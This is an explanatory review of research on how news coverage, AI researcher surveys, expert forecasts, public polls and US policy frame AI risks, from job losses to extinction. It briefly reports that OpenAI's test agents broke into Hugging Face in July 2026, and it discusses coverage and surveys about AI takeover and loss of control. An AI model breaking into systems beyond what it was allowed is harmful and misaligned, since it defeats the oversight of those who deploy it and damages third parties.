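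The progress frame, which covers AI's practical effects on people's lives, led with 35.5 percent. Scientific and technical uncertainty followed with 16 percent, then economic consequences with 13.1 percent. Ethics and morality came last. Despite its name, the progress frame also includes warnings about concrete dangers such as misuse, while stories about job losses count under economic consequences. In the hand-coding, favourable statements within the progress frame clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones.

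Zai and colleagues then analysed the same newspapers with software, which also ranked progress first and ethics last but rated most statements about progress as unfavourable. The program judged tone from word combinations without accounting for context, so it could score an article about software that detects tumours as negative. This is a good reason to distrust automated measures of tone, at least those from older software, and to rely more on counts of subjects.

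### From ChatGPT to late 2024

News coverage of AI surged after ChatGPT's release, according to Vicsek and colleagues, who cite a comparison of twelve countries in the Global North and South by Ittefaq and colleagues. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) collected 293,729 articles on generative AI published by mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. Because there is so much coverage, researchers have mostly analysed headlines, taken small samples or used software.

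Small samples suggest that the older pattern partly survived. In *Framing Generative AI* (*Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, 2026), Lee and Park found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discussed the societal and economic effects of generative AI more often than its cultural or political ones, and attributed responsibility for ethical problems more often to society than to individuals. Graves-Sandriman found that news stories presented both generative AI and big data as revolutionary and important, but only generative AI as human-like.

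*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest study of AI risks in the news. The researchers searched a database of online news for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and obtained the full text of 42,853 from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified 16,312 articles (38 percent) that reported a negative effect of AI and summarised each effect. It then sorted the effects into categories that two of the researchers had developed by labelling 1,060 summaries themselves.

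In the published ranking, existential risk comes fifth of six categories, with 7.24 percent of the articles that reported harm. Societal risks lead with 50.6 percent, followed by legal and rights-related risks with 32.9 percent. The two leading categories are very broad, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to extinction. Allaham and colleagues also give figures for their largest components:

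| Risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Effects on thinking and feeling, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Harmful content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

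Even with the categories split, journalists wrote about discrimination nearly twice as often as extinction, and about economic harm more than three times as often. An article could count in several rows, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

The ranking leaves out six categories because GPT-4o did not identify them reliably enough. One of these was structure and power, which would have included much of what critics of AI companies write about. The study therefore can't show whether journalists paid more attention to extinction or to the power of large companies. The model also made mistakes in the remaining categories. Allaham and colleagues checked its labels against their own and found that it had put about 15 percent of the summaries in a plainly wrong category.

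The team could download only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, and many of the rest were behind paywalls. The results therefore describe free news better than they describe newspapers such as the Journal.

Outlets in every region mentioned extinction far less often than the leading categories. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned it most, in about 9 percent of their articles on harm, and African outlets mentioned it least. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned extinction more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent) and environmental damage less often (0.7 percent versus 2.4 percent).

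*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers six countries over the same months with a different list of risks. The share of articles on harm that dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harm ranged from 25 percent in Israel to 45 percent in South Africa. The share that dealt with misuse by malicious people ranged from 31 percent in the United States to 39 percent in Australia. These two categories were the most common in every country except Israel, where discrimination and toxic content narrowly came second. Both studies draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

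This second study is most useful for showing the limits of counting articles by topic. Right-leaning American outlets wrote about discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles on harm, compared with 25 percent for left-leaning ones. In many of these articles, the right-leaning outlets complained of bias against conservatives, or of Google's Gemini model depicting America's founders as people of colour, rather than raising the concerns of AI ethics researchers. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman wrongly arrested by police after a facial recognition error. Both sets of articles are about discrimination, but they identify different victims and call for different remedies.

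On failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets also concentrated on weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or escape its control. This category includes both topics, so its 20 percent share of American articles on harm doesn't measure how much of the coverage was about extinction.

### January to June 2026

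Academic studies of the news tend to appear years after the articles they analyse, so the main count for the first half of 2026 comes from CARMA, a communications consultancy. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's analysis of 6,006 articles from 500 prominent outlets in 45 markets.

CARMA tracked 16 narratives. The four most common were, in order:

1. AI as a "productivity miracle"
2. AI as something that needs guardrails
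3. AI as a trusted partner
4. AI as an arms race

It tracked "AI as an existential threat" and "AI is out of control" separately, and neither reached the top four. Combining these two might have changed the order, and so might combining the two favourable business narratives, which would have increased their lead.

Coverage was less positive than in 2025. Positive articles fell from 57 to 47 percent and negative ones rose from 13 to 28 percent. Journalists wrote more about cybercrime, lawsuits, lost jobs and the use of AI in war. They still mentioned opportunities more often than risks, but the share of opportunities among these mentions fell from 72 to 67 percent.

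CARMA followed eight risks and measured each one's share of all mentions of risk. Job losses led with 20 percent, followed by misinformation with 19 and cybercrime with 18. Systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight came fifth with 13 percent. Bias had 5 percent and was much less prominent than in Allaham and colleagues' figures. But Allaham and colleagues counted articles that mentioned a risk at least once, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether journalists lost interest in discrimination between 2024 and 2026.

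Sanchis publishes no codebook or measure of agreement between coders. CARMA also sells advice to the kind of organisation that appears in this coverage, and the report ends with recommendations for public relations staff. The broad order of the figures matches academic work on earlier years, but they are less reliable as evidence about small changes or about narratives with unclear boundaries, such as "trusted partner". They also end before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July and the November argument about handing decisions to AI, both of which may have increased coverage of loss of control.

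### Who gets quoted

The best figures on who speaks in AI news differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things.

| Study | News from | What the percentages count | Company voices | Scientists or outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | Articles that cite at least one | 65% | 29% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Articles that cite at least one | 75% | 64% |
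| Zai and colleagues | 2020–2022 | Interpretations of AI, by speaker | 13% | 12% |
| Sanchis | 2026 | Leading groups of commentators | 55% | 14% |

Zai and colleagues identified whose interpretation each passage expressed and found that journalists supplied 62.6 percent of interpretations in their own words. Of the rest, companies and other economic speakers supplied about 36 percent and scientists about 31 percent. Sanchis, by contrast, gives journalists 2 percent of commentary, probably because CARMA counted them only when they appeared as commentators, not when they wrote ordinary articles. CARMA's figures are therefore more useful for studying who has standing in the news, while those from Zai and colleagues better show who frames it.

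Zai and colleagues also counted voices with software and got a third answer. Politicians ranked first, with almost a third of all voices, whereas human coders had given them 3.2 percent. The software looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, so "the minister visited the laboratory" counted as a contribution to the debate. It also missed most journalists, because they rarely name themselves in their own articles.

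In CARMA's summary, chief executives made up "almost half" of commentators, but its chart shows 30 percent, with other senior executives making up another 25 percent. Regulators made up 22 percent, and campaign groups and think tanks together made up 3 percent. Trade unions made up only 1 percent, even though job losses were the most common risk in the same coverage.

A few people account for much of the executives' share. CARMA's ten leading voices are all chief executives, and three-quarters of the attention they received went to Musk, Altman and Amodei.

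Articles that quote companies are friendlier to AI. Vicsek and colleagues separated sources with a stake in the product under discussion from everyone else, and counted university researchers as having a stake when they wrote or spoke about their own inventions. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent emphasised benefits, compared with 46 percent of those that also quoted others and 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

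These figures don't prove that the sources changed the articles, because the subject could explain both the choice of sources and the tone. A journalist covering a product launch will probably quote the company and describe what the product does, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will look for lawyers and victims. The best evidence that journalists can resist their sources comes from the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake. About a fifth of those still emphasised costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. This happened in 38 percent of such articles in The New York Times but only 7 percent in The Wall Street Journal.

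The evidence on politicians is less clear. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 63 percent of articles that quoted politicians or government officials emphasised costs. Zai and colleagues found that politicians and business people were the most euphoric about AI. Both findings could be right, because Vicsek and colleagues assessed whole articles, while Zai and colleagues assessed what the politicians themselves said. An article on a proposed law may focus on the harms that prompted it while quoting a minister who promises jobs. The samples also come from different countries, and neither includes many politicians.

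### Why companies supply so much of the framing

The simplest explanation is that companies produce events with a date, such as a new model, investment or partnership, which are easier to report than a gradual change in how banks assess loans. Chuan and colleagues found that 61 percent of the articles they studied presented AI through a particular event or example, while 27 percent discussed it in general terms. Business articles were especially likely to focus on an event or example, and articles about threats were more likely to be general. A company can prompt favourable coverage whenever it has something to launch, while someone worried about extinction usually has to wait for an open letter, a resignation or an accident.

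Companies also control access to the people and systems that journalists want to write about. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* points out that companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are gathering the resources and talent needed to build generative AI. This leaves fewer people who know how a leading system works and are free to speak about it independently. Reporters generally need a company's permission to see a new model early or interview the person who designed it. Former employees can fill part of the gap, and Vicsek and colleagues found that articles quoting them were much more critical. But former employees appeared in only 32 of the 208 articles, and activists in eight.

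Newsroom costs probably have the same effect. A reporter can turn a press release into an article in an afternoon because it comes with quotations, figures and a spokesperson to contact. Finding out whether an algorithm treats people unfairly can take months and may not produce a story. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with exposing some of the best-known cases, including the Dutch child benefit scandal and bias in COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. None of these content analyses measured what articles cost to produce, so this part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

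Zai and colleagues suggest another reason, a political one. In an election or referendum, parties and campaigns have a recognised place in the debate, so journalists have to report what they say. Events drove most AI coverage before 2023, which left journalists freer to choose speakers and interpret events themselves. Business people had an advantage because they were prominent, well funded and eager to talk. If this explanation is right, companies' share of the voices should fall as parliaments take up AI legislation. CARMA's figure of 22 percent for regulators fits this, but it is weak support because it is a single figure from a different kind of count.

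Executives who supply quotations don't always get good publicity. According to Sanchis, 11 percent of coverage of chief executives and AI in early 2026 was connected with layoffs, and 52 percent of those articles were negative. Executives talked about retraining and helping employees do more, but headlines often linked AI directly to job losses.

Anthropic's share of coverage of AI companies rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in early 2026, mostly because of its disputes with the American government over military use and export controls. During the same months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of catastrophic risks from AI. A company can therefore supply the extinction framing as well as the business one, and journalists who rely on executives as sources will repeat both.

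### Does extinction dominate the news?

Extinction did not dominate news about AI, by number of articles, in any period that these studies cover, although many people believe it does. Threats were the main topic of 34 of Chuan and colleagues' 399 articles. Vicsek and colleagues found only a few mentions of extinction in 208 articles. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, extinction made up 7.24 percent of the articles that reported harm, but only 2.8 percent of all the AI news they collected, or about 1,180 articles.

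The true figure could be higher for two reasons. The paywalled articles that Allaham and colleagues could not download may include the kind of long features that discuss extinction. Their model could also have missed up to about 30 percent of the relevant passages, judging by the standard it had to meet. Even if these two problems hid half of the articles on extinction, the share would still be under 6 percent.

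The closest support for the belief comes from CARMA, which reports that loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in news coverage in 2025, before cybercrime and other dangers overtook it. But loss of oversight covers much more than extinction. It includes, for example, a welfare office letting software cut off someone's payments without a person checking the decision. The coverage was also mostly about AI's opportunities.

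A framing can be rare in AI coverage overall but common in the most prominent articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a month, and three discuss extinction. If two of them are among the ten AI articles featured on its home page, a reader who sees only the home page will find extinction in a fifth of the AI news. To test whether something like this happens, researchers would have to compare extinction's share of headlines and opinion pieces with its share of all articles.

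Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies of headlines that found more emphasis on concerns and risks after ChatGPT's release, and another, not yet peer reviewed, that found positive coverage still dominant. A rise in alarming headlines doesn't show how many were about extinction, because headlines about cheating students or fake videos of politicians are alarming too. Even so, the rise could well have given readers the impression that the news was full of doom.

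The evidence on opinion pages consists of examples. In June 2022, after a Google engineer said the company's chatbot was sentient, a Washington Post columnist wondered whether "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues quote this as one of the most extreme statements in their sample, and describe such passages as a very minor part even of the Post's coverage. Two days later the Post published an article by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, former leaders of Google's ethical AI team, which urged journalists to hold powerful companies to account instead of being dazzled by their machines. Four years later, the Financial Times printed a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for companies run by AI agents, and then a warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that such companies could escape human control. Opinion editors probably like large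 claims about the future, and replies to them, more than news editors do, but nobody has yet shown how large the difference is.

The choice of speakers may add to the impression. The three people journalists feature most often, Musk, Altman and Amodei, have all warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. A reader who associates them with those warnings may think of extinction when they appear in an article about a data centre. None of the content analyses would record that, because the article doesn't mention extinction.

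Even a small share of coverage can amount to many articles. If 2.8 percent of the articles that JRC collected mentioned extinction, as in Allaham and colleagues' sample, European outlets would have published about 8,000 such articles between January 2022 and July 2025, or roughly six a day. Someone who follows AI closely could read about extinction every day and reasonably think that it dominated AI coverage.

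## What do AI researchers and the public worry about, and how far does the question decide the answer?

People who argue over how much attention extinction deserves often cite AI researchers' views, which two large surveys have measured. In one, the typical researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) as their greatest worry. The surveys asked different questions, so one person could easily give both answers, even though the results look contradictory.

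### Two surveys of researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About half gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two smaller random groups answered variants of that question. Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

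| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad", for example through extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

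For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited researchers with papers in an online research archive to answer a questionnaire in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", had no list of options. The team read the 3,718 answers to it and sorted them into categories.

The most common worry was malicious use, such as crime (10.6 percent), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Existential risk (3.4) was less common than bias (4.5) or hype about AI (5.1). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

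### Why both results can be true

Grace and colleagues asked how likely an outcome was, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked which worry came first. A researcher might give extinction a 10 percent chance and be almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud. If asked for a single worry, she may well name fraud, because it is already happening and she can picture the victims.

If the two surveys had reached the same people, this would have to be the usual pattern. Of every 100 researchers, 47 would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, but only three or four would name existential risk as their main worry. At least 43 of the 47 would therefore name something else.

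The best evidence that the questions explain most of the gap comes from Grace's own survey. The team showed 1,345 of its respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each one deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh, just behind bias. So researchers from the same pool whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 or 10 percent also put misinformation first, much as O'Donovan's respondents put misuse and misinformation near the top.

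This may be hard to accept for someone who takes the probabilities literally, because a 10 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, far worse than any plausible amount of fraud. Either the respondents didn't mean their probabilities very seriously or they don't rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm, and probably both are partly true. Grace and colleagues add that it's impossible to tell from their ratings whether people found a scenario concerning because it was likely or because it would be disastrous.

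People also separate how serious a problem is from whether they should work on it now. Grace's team described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system might give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. They generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

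People whose job is to prevent catastrophe show the same separation. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But 43 of them wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself. They were asked where extra resources should go, so some may have thought that the field already spends enough on AI takeover.

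### What counts as existential risk

The figure of 3.4 percent also depends on how O’Donovan and colleagues drew their categories. They had separate ones for several worries that many AI safety researchers would group together:

| Category | Share of answers | An answer the team put there |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share people's interests |
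| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and nobody is ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing power as AI systems become more capable |

These shares add up to 12 percent, which would put the combined category ahead of malicious use. The combined share is probably lower, because the team could give each answer up to three codes, so some answers may be counted more than once. It must be at least 4 percent, the share of the largest category. Some of the answers also have little to do with extinction. For example, a researcher who worries about high-stakes decisions might be thinking of a bank's loan software.

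A fair comparison would also merge other categories. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Even on the generous count of 12 percent, existential risk therefore stays well behind worries about how people use AI. The choice of count still affects the impression, because 12 percent is a sizeable minority and 3 percent is easy to dismiss. The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders, which matters when the categories are this similar.

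Grace's category is much broader because it combines extinction with disempowerment and covers every way AI could lead to either. A terrorist who used AI to design a deadly virus would count, whereas O'Donovan's team would probably have classified that fear as malicious use. Part of the gap between the surveys therefore comes from this difference in breadth.

Grace accepts that her broad category can mislead people. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, she writes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Headlines in January 2024 had reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

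O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar leap when they contrast their 3 percent with the prominence of existential risk in the media. Allaham and colleagues found that only 2.8 percent of the AI news articles they collected from 2022 to 2024 mentioned extinction. Mentioning a subject in an article is different from naming it as one's greatest worry, but these two figures aren't evidence that journalists were much more preoccupied with extinction than researchers were.

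Respondents' worries also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that it is. Of these, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10 percent versus 2). These answers date from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so a new survey might well find more people worried about loss of control.

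### Who answered

Most of the researchers either team contacted didn't reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6 percent response rate, but that figure matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited. Only 5,318, or 5.3 percent, finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited, because the team kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

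Grace uses the lowest figure when she compares the survey unfavourably with her own, which had a response rate of 15 percent. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because her 15 percent includes everyone who answered any question. If we count only people who finished, the rates are about 14 percent for her survey and 5 percent for O'Donovan's. Her rate is still much higher, probably in part because she offered respondents about $50 and sent many reminders, while O'Donovan's team offered no payment and sent two reminders.

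A low response rate distorts the results only if people's opinions affect whether they reply. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely as others to answer O'Donovan's survey, the true share would be 6.6 percent instead of the reported 3.4. If researchers who give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance were twice as likely as others to answer Grace's survey, the true share would be 31 percent instead of the reported 47. Even with biases this large, few researchers would name existential risk as their main worry, but many would still give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance.

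Selection bias is easier to assess in Grace's survey than in O'Donovan's. Grace's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent, so committed campaigners can't be the reason for that number. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably selected themselves to some extent, but they don't report comparable checks.

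The make-up of the field also affects the ranking. In O'Donovan's survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8 percent versus 4) but were only 18 percent of the respondents. With equal numbers of men and women, about 6 percent of respondents would have named bias. O'Donovan's sample was also broader than Grace's, since it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

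When respondents select themselves, that selection can affect the result more than anything else does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a version of Grace's main question before the event began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among Grace's researchers. The audience's median answer fell in the range from 40 to 60 percent. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event on existential risk tend to be worried about it already. The 25 percent from the summit has the same weakness. It reasonably summarizes the views of those 59 people but is very weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

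### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace's 2023 survey after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully instead of guessing.

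Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that Grace had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Several critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from funders who are worried about existential risk.

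Grace told Scientific American that there should be "at least one survey" on whether researchers take the risk seriously. Her *FAQ* answers this kind of criticism at more length, though without naming Dietterich. She writes that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. She also defends asking for guesses, because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and she thinks the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of the official who has to decide. She says there is little reason to please funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find.

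Dietterich is right that one of the four questions in the table required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. But researchers gave higher answers to the other three, which didn't require that assumption, so it doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

His broader complaint about emphasis is harder to answer. Asking for the probability of extinction invites people to treat it as a serious possibility, whatever they read beforehand. O'Donovan's open question avoids that problem, and very few people brought up extinction on their own. So although the 5 percent is decent evidence of what researchers say when asked about extinction, it is poor evidence of what they usually think about.

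Dietterich's refusal is one example of the bias critics suspect. Grace doubts there were many like him. Only about 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and most of them probably left before the third page, where extinction is first mentioned.

### How much the wording matters

In the second row of the first table, the median for extinction because people can't control AI was 10 percent, twice the median for extinction from AI for any reason. This is puzzling because losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second.

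Most of that doubling comes from respondents favoring round numbers. Those who gave a small probability tended to write 5 or 10 percent, and few chose anything in between. On the general question, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, so the median was 5 percent. On the control question, 51 percent did, so the median was 10 percent. A difference of four percentage points between groups of this size could be chance, but a newspaper that reported only the medians would make it look much larger.

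Other effects of wording in Grace's survey are too large to be due to chance. Researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect machines to be able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The format of the question mattered too. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50 percent point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

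In the most extreme case, another team asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One version gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the same form. Estimates in that version were nearly a million times lower. Critics have suggested that AI researchers who write "5%" might also mean something tiny. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who had a tiny chance in mind and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. That is a good answer for researchers, who are used to numbers, but they could mean 5 percent without having good grounds for it.

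The surveyed researchers' record as forecasters is mixed. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but AI systems were already producing original mathematics in 2026. Grace and colleagues describe the respondents as experts in AI who may lack general forecasting skill.

### What a panel of experts expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by questioning the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is normal technology, co-wrote the report. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

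Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Each person answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median experts answered:

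| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Grace's, which cover extinction or permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count for the panel but might not count for Grace. If people lost control of their future without anyone dying, that would count for Grace but not for the panel.

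The fivefold difference by 2100 suggests that much of the disagreement over catastrophic risk is about how fast AI will improve. Combining the two columns into a single estimate would require a probability for each world. The panel had earlier estimated what share of its experts would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030, which is not the probability of that scenario. The institute at first reported the answer, 23 percent, as the probability, then corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains.

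A few weeks later, between 16 June and 7 July, the panel answered questions about benefits. In the same rapid-progress scenario, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow. Experts also expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall to 500,000 a year by 2050, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A journalist who read only one set of answers could call the panel doomers or optimists, depending on which set it was.

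### How the public compares

The public is much less positive about AI than researchers are. In O'Donovan's survey, 9 percent of researchers said the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an official survey from 2023. Pew Research Center found a similar gap between American adults and AI experts in 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 76 percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. They also report that 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

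The two groups disagree less about what could go wrong. From a list of possible harms, both O'Donovan's researchers and the British public chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three. The public ranked worse customer service fourth. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's earlier report on the same survey, found that the researchers, despite their enthusiasm, thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

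A scale from optimist to pessimist also hides people who expect AI to do both a lot of good and a lot of harm. In a 2025 study that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard looked for such people among 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public. About 41 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Only 21 percent of the scientists were plainly positive. A poll that asked the scientists whether AI will be good or bad would force the largest group to pick a side.

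The gap between experts and the public can even reverse. In spring 2026, 57.5 percent of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But when the institute asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave it a 62 percent chance and the median member of the public 35 percent. The most likely explanation is that the public expects AI to have smaller effects of every kind. People can dislike AI's effects on jobs and friendships without expecting it to cause a disaster such as a power grid failure.

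Wording also affects public polls on jobs. Grace and colleagues collected three American polls from 2023. In one, 50 percent were concerned about AI replacing jobs; in another, 68 percent were concerned about mass unemployment; and in the third, 75 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Grace's team suggests that people worry less about extreme scenarios because they find them less likely. That doesn't explain why more people were concerned about mass unemployment than about AI replacing jobs, so differences between the polls' samples or formats probably mattered too.

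The most recent large poll, reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. Of the 2,140 American adults surveyed, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

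Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll resembles Grace's concern ratings more than O'Donovan's open question. Someone who rated human control as extremely important may still think about jobs first. The Associated Press, for its story on the poll, interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. "Human control" could also mean several things, from preventing an AI takeover to having a doctor check a diagnosis, so the result can't show how many Americans fear extinction.

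The poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found that about half of adults gave high importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about competition with other countries than about human control or protecting workers.

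## Which framings do governments adopt?

In the September 2026 poll, Americans cared more about keeping AI under human control than about competing with China. Their government's main plan for AI, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, has the opposite emphasis. It is titled "Winning the Race", and its primary goal is dominance in that race. Other governments use different framings. The European Union mostly regulates AI as a product that might violate people's rights, China's published plans present it mainly as a way to develop the economy, and India's government talks about sharing the benefits.

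### The race framing

The race framing depends on three premises: that one country can gain a lead in AI that its rivals can't later undo, that the rivals won't stop whatever that country does, and that any delay therefore makes defeat more likely. Someone who accepts all three will see a safety rule that slows American companies by six months as giving China six months to gain on them.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Senator Ted Cruz had already warned a Senate hearing in 2016 about ceding leadership to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

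President Biden's government restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT was released the next month, some of Biden's officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was publicly about safety and trust. But Axios reported in January 2025 that his senior officials said privately that they calculated every move to keep China from getting to AGI first, a goal that researchers would have missed if they had only counted the framings in officials' speeches.

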